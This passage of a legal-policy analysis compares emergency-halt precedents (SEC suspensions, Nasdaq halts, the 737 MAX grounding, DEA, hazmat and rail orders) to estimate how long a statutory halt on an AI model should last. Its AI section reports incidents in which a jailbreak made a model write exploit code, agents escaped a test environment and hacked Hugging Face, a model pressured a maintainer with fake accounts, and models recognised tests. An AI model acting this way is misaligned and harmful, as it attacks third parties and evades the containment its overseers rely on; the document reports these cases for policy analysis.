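The SEC replied that the order had stopped trading in Apotheca's shares but not the company's operations, and that shareholders could now buy and sell again. It also had to consider people who might have bought the stock based on bad information. But the commissioners conceded that the paperwork "may prevent quoting from resuming" and acknowledged "the practical difficulties of fully undoing" a suspension's consequences.

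Those concessions are better evidence than Apotheca's complaint, because the SEC made them while defending its own order. The opinion cites only the company's statement as evidence that the suspension ended the two deals. Five months before the suspension, Apotheca was already down to $2,942 in cash, and its auditors had substantial doubt that it could stay in business.

The case also shows that a hearing can do little after a short order. A company must file its petition before the suspension expires, but the SEC says it typically cannot decide one that quickly. The SEC can still cancel an expired order or grant relief from the order's lingering effects. It sometimes acts sooner, as in 2012, when it withdrew a suspension early after learning that the company had ended its registration five years before and so was not behind on its reports.

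The SEC says that the chance to be heard afterward satisfies due process, citing a 2016 decision of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. That partly answers the constitutional question that the majority in *Sloan* did not decide, at least for a single ten-day order. But a ruling 17 months later is of little use to a company whose brokers have stopped trading its stock.

### Nasdaq's halts after the SEC's suspensions

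Rule 15c2-11 exempts exchange-listed stocks, which resume trading as soon as a suspension ends, according to the SEC's bulletin. But QMMM's stock did not resume trading when the SEC's order expired on October 10, 2025, because Nasdaq imposed its own halt the next day (Nasdaq, 2026). That halt had lasted 249 days by June 17, 2026, when Nasdaq notified the company that it would delist the stock. The SEC's order had stopped trading for 12 days, counting the weekend.

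Other companies had the same experience. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government reported that the exchanges had followed the SEC's suspensions with longer halts of their own in nearly all of 14 cases. One of the companies was Pitanium, a Hong Kong cosmetics brand. The SEC had suspended trading in its shares the previous October. Pitanium said it had given Nasdaq's reviewer everything requested so far, but it still did not know when its shares would trade again.

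QMMM Holdings' *QMMM Announces Receipt of Delisting Notice from Nasdaq* (2026) gives Nasdaq Rule 4120(a)(5) as the basis for the company's halt. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2026) describes part (B) of that rule as allowing Nasdaq to halt a stock when it asks the company for information about whether the company meets the listing requirements. The description includes no maximum length for the halt.

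Shareholders cannot get around such a halt by using another market. The SEC says that when a stock's main exchange declares a regulatory halt, other venues must also stop trading the stock until the main exchange clears it to resume.

The SEC does supervise these halts, but its rule does not limit how many days they can last. Under Rule 12d2-1, set out in the SEC's *Suspension of Trading, Withdrawal, and Striking From Listing and Registration*, an exchange may continue a suspension until the agency concludes that the exchange designed it to evade the rules on removing stocks from listing. The exchange must also promptly report any change in its reasons for the suspension.

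*Sloan* does not settle whether these halts are lawful, because the Court interpreted a limit on the SEC's own orders, and Nasdaq is a private company that enforces its own rules under SEC supervision. The argument that the halts evade the cap would be stronger if the SEC had arranged them. Tejal Shah, a former official in the SEC's New York office, told Bloomberg that their timing suggested coordination, but that is an inference, and both the SEC and Nasdaq declined to comment. Whether or not the SEC arranged the halts, QMMM's shareholders were in much the same position as Canadian Javelin's. They could not sell their shares for months, and the SEC, which first suspended trading, had found no wrongdoing by the company.

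### From a halt to a delisting

For most of that time, Nasdaq did not believe it could delist these companies over the suspected manipulation that had prompted the SEC's suspensions. In a filing of February 20, 2026, when it had already been halting stocks for months, Nasdaq told the SEC that it had no authority to delist a company because of misconduct by unrelated third parties.

Nasdaq asked for a new rule, IM-5101-4, and the SEC approved it on June 3, 2026. Two weeks later Nasdaq applied it to QMMM. Smart Digital Group (2026), which the SEC had suspended on the same day as QMMM, announced on June 23 that it too had received a delisting notice.

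The SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) approves a rule that lets Nasdaq delist a company even if it meets every listing requirement and had no part in any manipulation. The stock's trading must suggest manipulation, the SEC must have suspended that trading under Section 12(k), and Nasdaq must determine that delisting is necessary to protect investors. Nasdaq considers factors including the company's location, whether enough investors hold and trade the shares, and whether regulators have had concerns about the company's advisers.

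An SEC suspension has a legal consequence after it expires, because Nasdaq can use this rule only if the SEC has suspended trading in the stock. The Small Public Company Coalition, which opposed the rule, warned that a suspension could become "the trigger for immediate and effectively indefinite removal" from an exchange. It also complained that the rule would punish the victims of manipulation. Others feared that a competitor could manipulate a company's stock to get it delisted.

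Nasdaq answered that SEC suspensions are very rare and that delisting would never follow automatically. A company would receive written reasons and could appeal to a hearings panel, then to a review council, then to the SEC. The SEC agreed that this procedure was fair. It also accepted that a stock that outsiders can manipulate may have too few investors to support an orderly market. That is a reasonable ground for delisting, but it concerns the stock's future and does not explain why the halt had to last eight months.

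In QMMM's case, the right to appeal was also less useful than it sounds. The SEC noted that a company could stay listed while it appealed. QMMM said it would appeal, but Nasdaq's halt was to continue until the appeal ended, so the shares would be listed on Nasdaq but nobody could trade them there. Nasdaq also cited the company's late annual report as a separate ground for delisting. Delisting might give shareholders their first chance to sell since the halt, because Nasdaq said the stock might then be eligible for over-the-counter trading. Brokers would generally have to satisfy Rule 15c2-11 before quoting it there.

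### The slower route in Section 12(j)

The SEC can stop trading in a security for longer than ten days under Section 12(j) of the Exchange Act, which the Supreme Court relied on in *Sloan*. The agency can suspend the security's registration for up to twelve months or revoke it, but only after offering a hearing and finding, on the record, that the company broke the Act or the rules under it.

Section 12(j) requires much more of the SEC than a ten-day suspension does. In *Apotheca* the agency did not have to prove that a press release was false or that anyone meant to mislead. To use Section 12(j), it would have had to prove that the company had violated a specific provision, and the company could have contested the evidence before losing its registration.

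Section 12(j) also does not help when outsiders are to blame, a gap Justice Blackmun pointed out in *Sloan*. QMMM's late annual report might support a case, since the Exchange Act requires such reports. That case would address the lack of current accounts but would not establish who promoted the shares on social media.

The gap helps explain why the exchanges' halts matter so much. Nasdaq had halted trading in QMMM for about two-thirds of the Section 12(j) maximum by the time it issued a delisting decision that the company could take to a hearings panel. When Congress gave the SEC the power to impose suspensions of comparable length, it required the hearing to come first.

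### A ten-day suspension as a bridge

In July 2026, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, and Senator Rick Scott proposed using a short suspension to prepare for a permanent measure. According to the committee's *Moolenaar, Sen. Rick Scott Call on SEC to Restrict Capital Flows* (2026), the Department of War had added 65 entities on June 8 to its list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Moolenaar and Scott argued that such companies should not trade on US exchanges.

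A letter to the SEC's chairman, released by the Office of Senator Rick Scott (2026), asked the agency to suspend a company's securities for ten business days when the government adds the company to a sanctions list. The request covered companies based in a "foreign country of concern" or owned by that country's government or one of its entities. The suspension would give the SEC time to assess whether "more permanent action is warranted," while "signaling to the market that designation carries consequences."

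The first of these aims fits *Sloan*, where the Court understood the ten days as time to prepare other remedies. The second is harder to defend, because an order meant to show that a listing has consequences is closer to a penalty that the SEC would impose before any hearing. Section 12(k) also requires the SEC to form its own opinion that investors need protection, and a policy of suspending every company that another agency puts on a list would leave little room for that judgment.

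The larger difficulty would come on the eleventh day, when under *Sloan* the SEC could not suspend the stock again just because the company was still on the list. Section 12(j) requires a violation of the securities laws, and appearing on a list of military companies is not one. Nasdaq's new delisting rule requires trading that suggests manipulation. Unless another authority acted or someone wrote a new rule, trading in an exchange-listed stock would normally resume.

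The same order would affect an over-the-counter stock differently. Rule 15c2-11 applies after a suspension whatever the reason for it, so brokers would generally have to complete a review even if nobody doubted the company's accounts. The rule has an exception for companies that meet certain tests of size and trading volume, so the largest might avoid the review. The lasting harm would depend more on where the stock traded and how large the company was than on the danger that led to the suspension.

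### Conditions for re-entry

There is a good case that Rule 15c2-11 respects the ten-day cap. It restricts brokers' quotations but allows unsolicited trading to resume. Most of its requirements are not specific to suspended companies, because a broker must normally do the same review before quoting any new over-the-counter stock. The SEC adopted it as a general rule, so everyone can know the conditions in advance. The rule also serves the purpose the Court had in mind when it said the SEC could publish what it knew and let investors decide. Reopening the market without reliable information would expose buyers to the danger that justified the suspension.

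The objection is that a right to trade is worth little when nobody is quoting a price. The SEC can trigger the process with an untested opinion, and the company needs a willing broker to complete it. The 60-day waiting period is the hardest part to justify because it applies specifically to suspended stocks and lasts several times as long as the suspension. But its effect is limited, since a broker who completes the review can start quoting sooner.

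On balance, Rule 15c2-11 looks more like a safeguard than a way around the cap, though an expensive one for small companies. Nasdaq's long halts are harder to reconcile with the cap, because Pitanium could answer every question and still not know what else it had to show or how long Nasdaq had to decide. An exchange may need time to examine a suspicious stock, and the public may be safer while it does, but a re-entry condition is easier to defend when the company knows what it has to do and someone has to rule on whether it has done it.

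The same problem would arise if an AI halt expired but the developer could not restart the model until it passed a safety test. If a statute capped the halt at 90 days and the agency then took another four months to design and run the test, the model would stay off for about seven months. A test may still be justified, because it addresses the danger directly and gives the developer a way to end the restriction. The statute should say who runs the test, what standard the model has to meet and when the result is due. It should also say what happens if no qualified tester is available, or the developer could end up like a suspended company whose stock no broker will quote. If the agency can delay the result indefinitely, the test extends the halt, and the drafter should count the testing time toward the limit.

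## Estimating how long an AI halt must last

A 90-day cap on an AI halt is ample if the work done during it takes three weeks, but far too short if that work takes six months. The work consists of establishing what happened, devising a fix, testing the fix, and deciding whether to restart. The length of past orders is a poor guide to how long these steps take. The SEC twice kept trading in Canadian Javelin stock suspended for more than a year, but it had no deadline for finishing its work. Several incidents in 2026 provide better evidence, because the people involved recorded when they completed some of the steps.

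### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

The AI developer Anthropic released two models on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world.

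Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for every customer. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so a restriction on foreigners stopped deployment altogether.

The order had no end date. Lutnick wrote that the license requirement applied "until further notice," according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). On June 18, four House members from both parties sent him a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking what criteria he would use to rescind the requirement, who would decide, and when. They requested a reply by June 26.

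On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time." He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable 5 the next day. The controls lasted 18 days, and Fable 5's users waited 19 days for general access to begin returning.

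Lutnick's decision ended the order after much technical work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their technique made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic reviewed the report, tried the same tasks on other models, and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and government researchers tested the classifier. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes "intense, daily talks" throughout.

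Lutnick also cited Anthropic's promises to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on later releases, and report malicious activity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. A developer could not have known on June 12 that these promises would help end the order.

All four parts of the work fitted into 18 days, but the case was unusually easy. Amazon's researchers had documented the fault before the order began, and Anthropic could fix it by adding a filter, without retraining the model. Anthropic also considered the fault minor, because much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company has an interest in that view, but Lutnick's first letter gave no reasons to compare with it. Either way, 18 days is closer to a minimum than to a typical figure.

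### Establishing what happened

A month later, OpenAI faced a harder investigation. It was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws when run as agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and, between July 11 and 13, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on July 19, and the next day staff connected it to the break-in.

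Explaining the agents' behavior took longer. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, sent a team of three to OpenAI on July 29 for a planned two-day visit. The team returned for two days on August 5 to clear up questions about the data, and for two more on August 15 to examine a fuller set of transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26, 38 days after the alert.

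The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators had around 1,300 transcripts to study, which were so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable. They concentrated on one week in July and did not cover OpenAI's earlier training incidents, the later break-in to its own systems, or its planned repairs.

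The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks outside researchers need to explain the cause fully: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. METR also recommends ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to learn how it affected the model's behavior. METR does not estimate how long such an inquiry would take, but it suggests that narrower initial investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

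The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026. During one of its tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* about three months later, in October. It had run the test itself, so it did not have to negotiate for access to the records. Its researchers reconstructed the events and also replayed the scenario with different instructions and models.

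Neither case had a statutory deadline, and a deadline might have sped up the work. But OpenAI invited METR in and gave it more data when METR asked. An agency would need longer if the developer contested every request. Forty-five days is a reasonable allowance for establishing the main facts when the developer cooperates, and three months is reasonable when finding the cause requires experiments.

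### Devising a fix

OpenAI had already tried to fix the problem before the attack on Hugging Face. Its agents had been misusing Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and the service crashed on July 4. According to OpenAI's later technical report, staff responded to an alert on July 5 and found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, removed the shared credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and by July 9 an agent had found another flaw and reached the internet again.

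The two-day stop gave the staff enough time to patch the flaw they knew about in Artifactory, but not enough to learn what the agents were doing or that hundreds of them could cooperate. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents using the message board, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not understand why this mattered.

The second response was much larger. OpenAI blocked the test on July 20 and by July 23 had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, although it found and stopped another version on July 29. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behavior) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that its largest planned training run was still on hold, along with a significant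 number of smaller workloads. The large run was still on hold on August 26, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted on October 1, after 11 days. Models now train in offline environments, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to attack the barriers, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

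OpenAI restarted on October 1, 88 days after the first repair on July 5. That is roughly how long a well-funded developer took to get from its first attempt at containment to containment it was willing to rely on when training its best models. It was not an 88-day halt, because much of OpenAI's research continued during that time.

The time needed for a fix also depends on which activity the agency has stopped. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. If an order covered only deployment, the developer might therefore have most of a fix already. Internal use and training are harder to fix because developers often switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible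 and to distrust unauthorized instructions, but it hasn't said when it will finish. Allowing 60 days for a fix is a judgment that falls between the short time Anthropic needed for its classifier and OpenAI's 88 days. A fix that required extensive retraining could easily take longer.

### Testing and deciding

Models may behave differently when they suspect a test, which makes testing harder. When the UK institute replayed its incident, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often wrote that they were being tested, so the improvement might not hold outside a test. A careful tester would need to build more realistic scenarios and repeat the trials, which takes time even when each trial is quick.

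The nearest thing to a published estimate for this stage comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply whether or not anything had gone wrong, so it does not include time to investigate an accident or repair a fault. The figure is a proposal and does not come from a completed test.

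A legislature that caps the length of an AI halt has to choose a number, and it will choose better if it first estimates how long developers would need to meet reasonable safety standards. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, would object to setting a number at all. She argued that pacing AI development means giving developers "enough time" to meet those standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That is a sensible aim for a developer running its own pause, but it doesn't tell a legislature how long the cap should be.

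The last stage is deciding whether to allow a restart. Lutnick took at most a few days to decide once the safeguards were ready, but he did not have to publish findings or hold a hearing. The SEC took more than 17 months to rule on Apotheca's petition. An agency that must read the test results, hear the developer and write down its reasons could reasonably do all three in 30 days. Adding 45 days for testing gives 75 days, the midpoint of Amodei's range.

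### The 737 MAX's 616 days

A halt that lasts until someone repairs a technical fault can last more than a year. On March 13, 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes in less than five months killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading caused an automatic system to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The FAA's order had no end date, and the agency rescinded it on November 18, 2020, after 616 days.

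Boeing had begun changing the software before the grounding. Two days before ordering the grounding, the FAA said it expected to require the changes by April 2019. But in June 2019, FAA pilots using a simulator found another problem, involving a fault in a flight control computer. Boeing redesigned the system so that the plane's two flight control computers would check each other, and reviewers raised further concerns, including one about the wiring.

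| Period | Days | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| March 13, 2019, to June 29, 2020 | 474 | Investigation, redesign, and preparation for certification flights |
| June 29 to August 3, 2020 | 35 | Certification flights and drafting of the required changes |
| August 3 to November 18, 2020 | 107 | Public comment, review of pilot training, and the final decision |

About 77% of the time passed before the certification flights began. Most of the delay came from finding out what was wrong and designing a repair that withstood scrutiny, but even the period after the flights began was longer than a 90-day cap. After the order was lifted, airlines still had to modify each plane and train their pilots before returning the planes to service.

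Drafters should not copy the FAA's 616 days into an AI statute. Testing a model could be faster, because testers can run thousands of trials at once, while an aircraft needs test flights and the confidence of regulators around the world. But the FAA had an established procedure for certifying the product, which an AI agency would lack. Anthropic wrote after the June order that the industry had no agreed way even to describe the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Drafters should also be wary of early forecasts, since the FAA's was wrong by about 19 months even though the agency knew the product well.

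### What a long halt costs one developer

A leading AI developer could lose its position during a six-month halt. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on an index in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied it. Neither company had a large enough lead to stay ahead through even a short halt.

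A halted developer's rivals may be only months behind. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best downloadable American model, was about six months behind. If a halted developer made no progress while these rivals kept their pace, the makers of Kimi would catch up halfway through a six-month halt, and Amazon would catch up at about the end. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

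These figures compare released models, but the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. The figures apply best to an order that stops training, since research could continue under a halt on deployment alone. The investigation is cheap by comparison. Experts estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

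The narrow gaps also make a long halt less useful to the public. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones with openly available code, to match the abilities its agents showed in July. If any model that capable is dangerous, stopping one company may delay the danger by only a few months. A longer halt is easier to justify when the danger comes from one developer's weak containment or from the way it trained a particular model. Both were true of the Hugging Face attack, which was driven largely by a single, unusually persistent research model.

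Competition makes it risky to rely on companies to halt voluntarily for long enough. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI voluntarily slowed the release of Astra that August, so companies do sometimes hold back despite commercial pressure. But a company that expects to lose its competitive position in three months has a strong reason to restart as soon as it has a plausible fix, as OpenAI did on July 7.

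### Short, middle and long halts

The short estimate below rounds the length of the Commerce order up to three weeks. The order's four stages overlapped, so the time assigned to each is an assumption. The middle estimate uses the allowances for an unexplained fault and a cooperative developer. In the long estimate, the first fix fails its test, and the developer has to design and test another.

| Calendar days for each part | Short: known fault, added filter | Middle: unexplained fault | Long: first fix fails |
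|---|---|---|---|
| Establishing what happened | 7 | 45 | 45 |
| Devising a fix | 7 | 60 | 120 |
| Testing the fix | 4 | 45 | 90 |
| Deciding on restart | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | **21** | **180** | **285** |

A single failed test adds 105 days, more than any other uncertainty in the table. Overlapping the stages would save time, since a developer can start on containment while investigators are still reading transcripts, but it also risks repeating OpenAI's mistake of July 5, when staff repaired the wrong thing.

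The worked examples that follow use the six-month case in the middle column. An agency stops the training and internal use of one model after agents running on the model break out of a test environment. Investigators report on day 45, the developer finishes its fix on day 105, testers deliver their results on day 150, and the agency decides on day 180. If the statute capped the halt at 90 days and did not allow renewal, the developer could lawfully restart the model 15 days before the fix was ready.

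## Choosing what ends the order and what follows it

A fixed cap ends an order whether or not the danger has passed. A statute can instead let the order last until a proceeding finishes, lapse if the agency takes too long to answer an objection, or continue until the developer has made specified repairs. Federal law uses each of these endings, so a drafter can check how they have worked for court orders, drug registrations, dangerous cargo and commuter trains.

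### A fixed date

A temporary restraining order is a judge's command to stop doing something until the court can hold a hearing. Judges sometimes issue one without notifying the person it binds, much as an agency issues a summary order. Rule 65(b) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* limits an order issued without notice to 14 days. Before it expires, the judge may extend it "for a like period" for good cause, and must record the reasons. The maximum is therefore 28 days, unless the restrained party agrees to more. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 65* has the same terms.

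With a fixed date, both sides know when the order will end, and anyone who wants it to continue has to ask in time. In *Sample Farms, LLC v. ConocoPhillips Company* (2015), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma, the plaintiffs asked for more time late on the day before their order expired, and the judge found their grounds insufficient. The cap also applies when a judge forgets to set a date. In *State of Maine v. Fri* (1973), a federal appeals court treated an order with no stated length as limited to the ten days the rule then allowed.

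The drawback of a fixed date is that it stays the same however the work is going. A 28-day limit would end an AI halt 17 days before the investigators deliver their report in the six-month case. An official who sees the deadline coming while the danger remains will be tempted to keep the order going past it.

A district judge did that in the case that became *Sampson v. Murray* (1974). Jeanne Murray was a probationary employee of the federal General Services Administration. The agency told her it would dismiss her on May 29, 1971, and she sued, claiming that it had skipped required steps. On May 28 the judge issued a temporary restraining order that kept her in her job. At the next hearing he wanted to question the official who had signed her dismissal letter, but the government would not produce him. The judge continued the order "until he shows up," according to the transcript quoted in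 the Supreme Court dissent. The order had been in force for 998 days when the Supreme Court decided the case on February 19, 1974, and the official had still not appeared.

Justice Rehnquist, who wrote *Sloan* four years later, held that a restraining order continued past its time limit should count as a preliminary injunction, at least in a case like Murray's. A preliminary injunction is a longer order that a judge can issue after hearing both sides, and the losing party can appeal it at once. Restraining orders generally cannot be appealed. Rehnquist reasoned that if the label decided whether an order could be appealed, a judge could avoid review by calling every order temporary and would have "virtually unlimited authority over the parties." The Court then judged the order as a preliminary injunction and reversed it because Murray had not shown irreparable harm, since she could recover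 her lost pay if she won.

The Court reached a different result that year in *Granny Goose Foods, Inc. v. Teamsters*. A federal judge had refused to dissolve a May 1970 restraining order against a union but never replaced it with an injunction. When the union resumed its strike on November 30, the judge held it in contempt. The Supreme Court sided with the union. It held that unless a court clearly announces a longer order, the restrained party "may reasonably assume" that the first one has expired on time.

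The judge in Murray's case had openly continued the order, unlike the judge in the union's case. An overdue order can therefore remain in effect until an appeals court reviews it, or lapse without any announcement. A developer deciding whether to restart a model should not have to guess which has happened. The statute can prevent this by providing that an AI halt has no effect after its expiry date unless it was extended in writing before then.

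Some courts have no fixed time limit. Maine's courts dropped their ten-day limit in 1967 and let each judge choose how long an order lasts, although the committee behind the change expected judges to set "only a very limited" duration. Legislators can trust a judge with that choice more easily than an agency, because the judge decides between two other parties, while the agency would be setting the length of an order that it wanted.

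### The end of a proceeding

Doctors, pharmacies and drug wholesalers need a registration to handle controlled drugs. Under Section 824(d) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General can suspend a registration immediately on finding "an imminent danger to the public health or safety." The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which exercises this power, must begin proceedings against the registrant at the same time. The suspension lasts until "the conclusion of such proceedings, including judicial review thereof," unless the Attorney General withdraws it or a court dissolves it first.

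This protects the public well because the suspension cannot expire during a slow investigation and leave people unprotected before the final decision. But the agency already has most of what it would gain by winning, so it has little reason to hurry.

The DEA has been slow to decide immediate suspension cases. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the DEA took an average of 647 days to reach a final decision in 2008. The average had fallen to 459 days by 2012, but the DEA's own goal was 180. The inspector general's full report attributed much of the delay to the DEA's Administrator. After an administrative judge sent a recommended decision, the Administrator took an average of 203 days to rule, which was longer than the goal for the whole case.

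Those averages are old, and a later report by the inspector general found that the DEA rarely used immediate suspensions from 2013 on. Individual cases since then have still taken a long time. The DEA suspended a pharmacy in Titusville, Florida, on June 1, 2023, and published its final decision 510 days later, in *Itani Family Pharmacy, PLC; Decision And Order* (2024). The interval was more than two years in *Keith Ky Ly, D.O.; Decision and Order* (2015) and nearly six years in *Turning Tide, Inc. Decision and Order* (2016).

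A suspension is not always in force for as long as the case lasts. The DEA suspended Morris & Dickson, a Louisiana drug wholesaler, in May 2018 and published its decision five years later, but in the meantime the company obtained a temporary restraining order that stopped the DEA from enforcing the suspension. The ability to go to court is the registrant's main protection in this design, but a company that contests the final decision may prolong its own suspension, because the suspension continues through judicial review unless a judge lifts it.

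Bank regulators can issue temporary cease-and-desist orders under Section 1818(c) of Title 12 while they pursue permanent ones. Congress gave the regulators of farm lenders and housing-finance companies similar powers. Under the U.S. Code's farm credit provisions, a temporary order stays in force until the regulator dismisses the charges or, if it issues a final order, until the "effective date of such order." A final order against a bank normally takes effect 30 days after service, so if the temporary order ended on the day of the decision instead, the bank would be unrestricted for a month.

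The inspector general's figures cover only drug cases, and bank cases may move faster. But an AI agency that worked at the DEA's 2012 pace would keep a model shut down for 459 days, two and a half times as long as the six-month case requires. A drafter who chooses this ending has to set a deadline for the proceeding itself.

### Lapse if the agency does not decide

Congress put a deadline of this kind into the law on hazardous cargo. Under Section 5121(d) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation can ban a shipment or take a vehicle out of service without a hearing if a hazard is imminent. Anyone who objects has 20 calendar days from the date of the order to petition for review. If the department does not finish the review within 30 days of the petition, the order ends, unless the Secretary determines in writing that the hazard "continues to exist."

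This changes what happens when the agency does nothing. In a drug case, delay keeps the suspension in effect, but in a hazardous-materials case it ends the order. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Petitions for review of emergency orders* therefore requires the official who hears the case to issue a report within 25 days of receiving the petition, which leaves five days for a decision.

The protection is limited because the 30 days start only when someone files a petition. If nobody does, the order has no automatic end, so a small company that cannot afford a lawyer could stay under it indefinitely. Pipeline orders have the same problem. Bracewell's *PHMSA Updates its Latest Enforcement Tool*, a law firm's note on the pipeline regulator's emergency orders, highlights the case in which no operator petitions. But if a pipeline order is still in force after 365 days, the Code of Federal Regulations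 requires the agency to reassess the hazard and then either rescind the order or begin writing a general rule.

The written determination can also keep an order in force past the deadline. Suppose an AI agency halts a model under a copy of Section 5121(d), and the developer petitions on day 5. The agency must decide by day 35, but the investigators will not report until day 45. The agency will almost certainly state in writing that the hazard continues, because nobody will yet have evidence that it has ended. Under the hazardous-materials regulation, the order then remains in force until the agency decides the petition. No second 30-day deadline applies, so the order has no fixed end.

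That signature still has some value because an identifiable official has to examine the case and state in writing that the danger remains, which the SEC seldom did for Canadian Javelin. A drafter could make the signature more useful by using the renewal clause to require a new determination at intervals.

Small differences in wording change how much time the agency gets. Railroad emergency orders can also lapse after 30 days, but under Section 20104 of Title 49 the period runs from the date of the order. If a railroad petitions on day 28, the department has two days to finish the review or sign a determination. For hazardous-materials orders the period runs from the petition, so if a shipper petitions on day 20, the department has until day 50. Starting the period at the order gives the public and the company a definite date, but the company can petition so late that the agency has almost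 no time to hear the objection. Starting it at the petition avoids that problem but sets no date if nobody petitions.

A lapse can also free something dangerous by accident. Congress once applied the same kind of clause to orders from the officials who regulated security at chemical plants. Those orders would "vacate automatically" after 30 days unless there was a decision or a finding that the threat continued. If an official misses the date because of illness or a misplaced file, the restriction ends even though nobody has concluded that it is safe to end it. The agency only has to sign a page on time to prevent this, but a new AI agency with few staff and several halts under way could still fail to do so.

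### Conditions stated in the order

Rescission conditions are facts, stated in the order, that require the agency to lift it. They let the developer influence how long the halt lasts. Section 20104 contains an early form of the idea by requiring a railroad emergency order to set out "standards and procedures for obtaining relief."

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) applied that provision to Philadelphia's commuter trains. In 2025, five Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority (SEPTA) trains with Silverliner IV cars from the mid-1970s caught fire or overheated. One car failed twice, apparently because workers had installed the wrong replacement part after the first incident. On October 1, the FRA issued the *Emergency Order Establishing Additional Requirements for Ensuring the Safe Operation* (2025), which had no end date. It required SEPTA to take all 225 or so cars out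 of service in groups for inspection, but did not stop the trains altogether.

SEPTA could end the order either by completing 14 numbered actions and certifying that it had done so, or by retiring the Silverliner IV cars from service. Some actions were due in seven days and others in 30. They included inspecting every car and installing circuits that shut off the power when equipment overheats. If the FRA refused a request to lift the order, it had to describe in writing what SEPTA still needed to do. SEPTA therefore knew far more about its position than Pitanium did under Nasdaq's halt, or than Anthropic did after Secretary Lutnick's first letter.

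The conditions later changed. On October 27 SEPTA asked for more time to finish the inspections and install the circuits. The FRA granted both extensions on October 31, but gave SEPTA until December 5 to install the circuits, not December 15 as it had requested. In the same notice, the Federal Register's *Emergency Order to Prevent Fire Hazards on Passenger Equipment Operated by SEPTA* (2025), the FRA added three conditions, bringing the total to 17. These required safety briefings for train crews and mechanics, and a weekly review of the inspection findings. All three were sensible, and investigators often discover that another repair is needed. But an agency that can add conditions at any time can keep postponing the end of the order.

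SEPTA then announced in January 2026, on its page *Responding to the Federal Railroad Administration Emergency Order*, that regular schedules would resume on January 12. The page still listed the circuits as unfinished because SEPTA needed more thermal wire from its suppliers. A halted developer waiting for a qualified tester would be in the same position.

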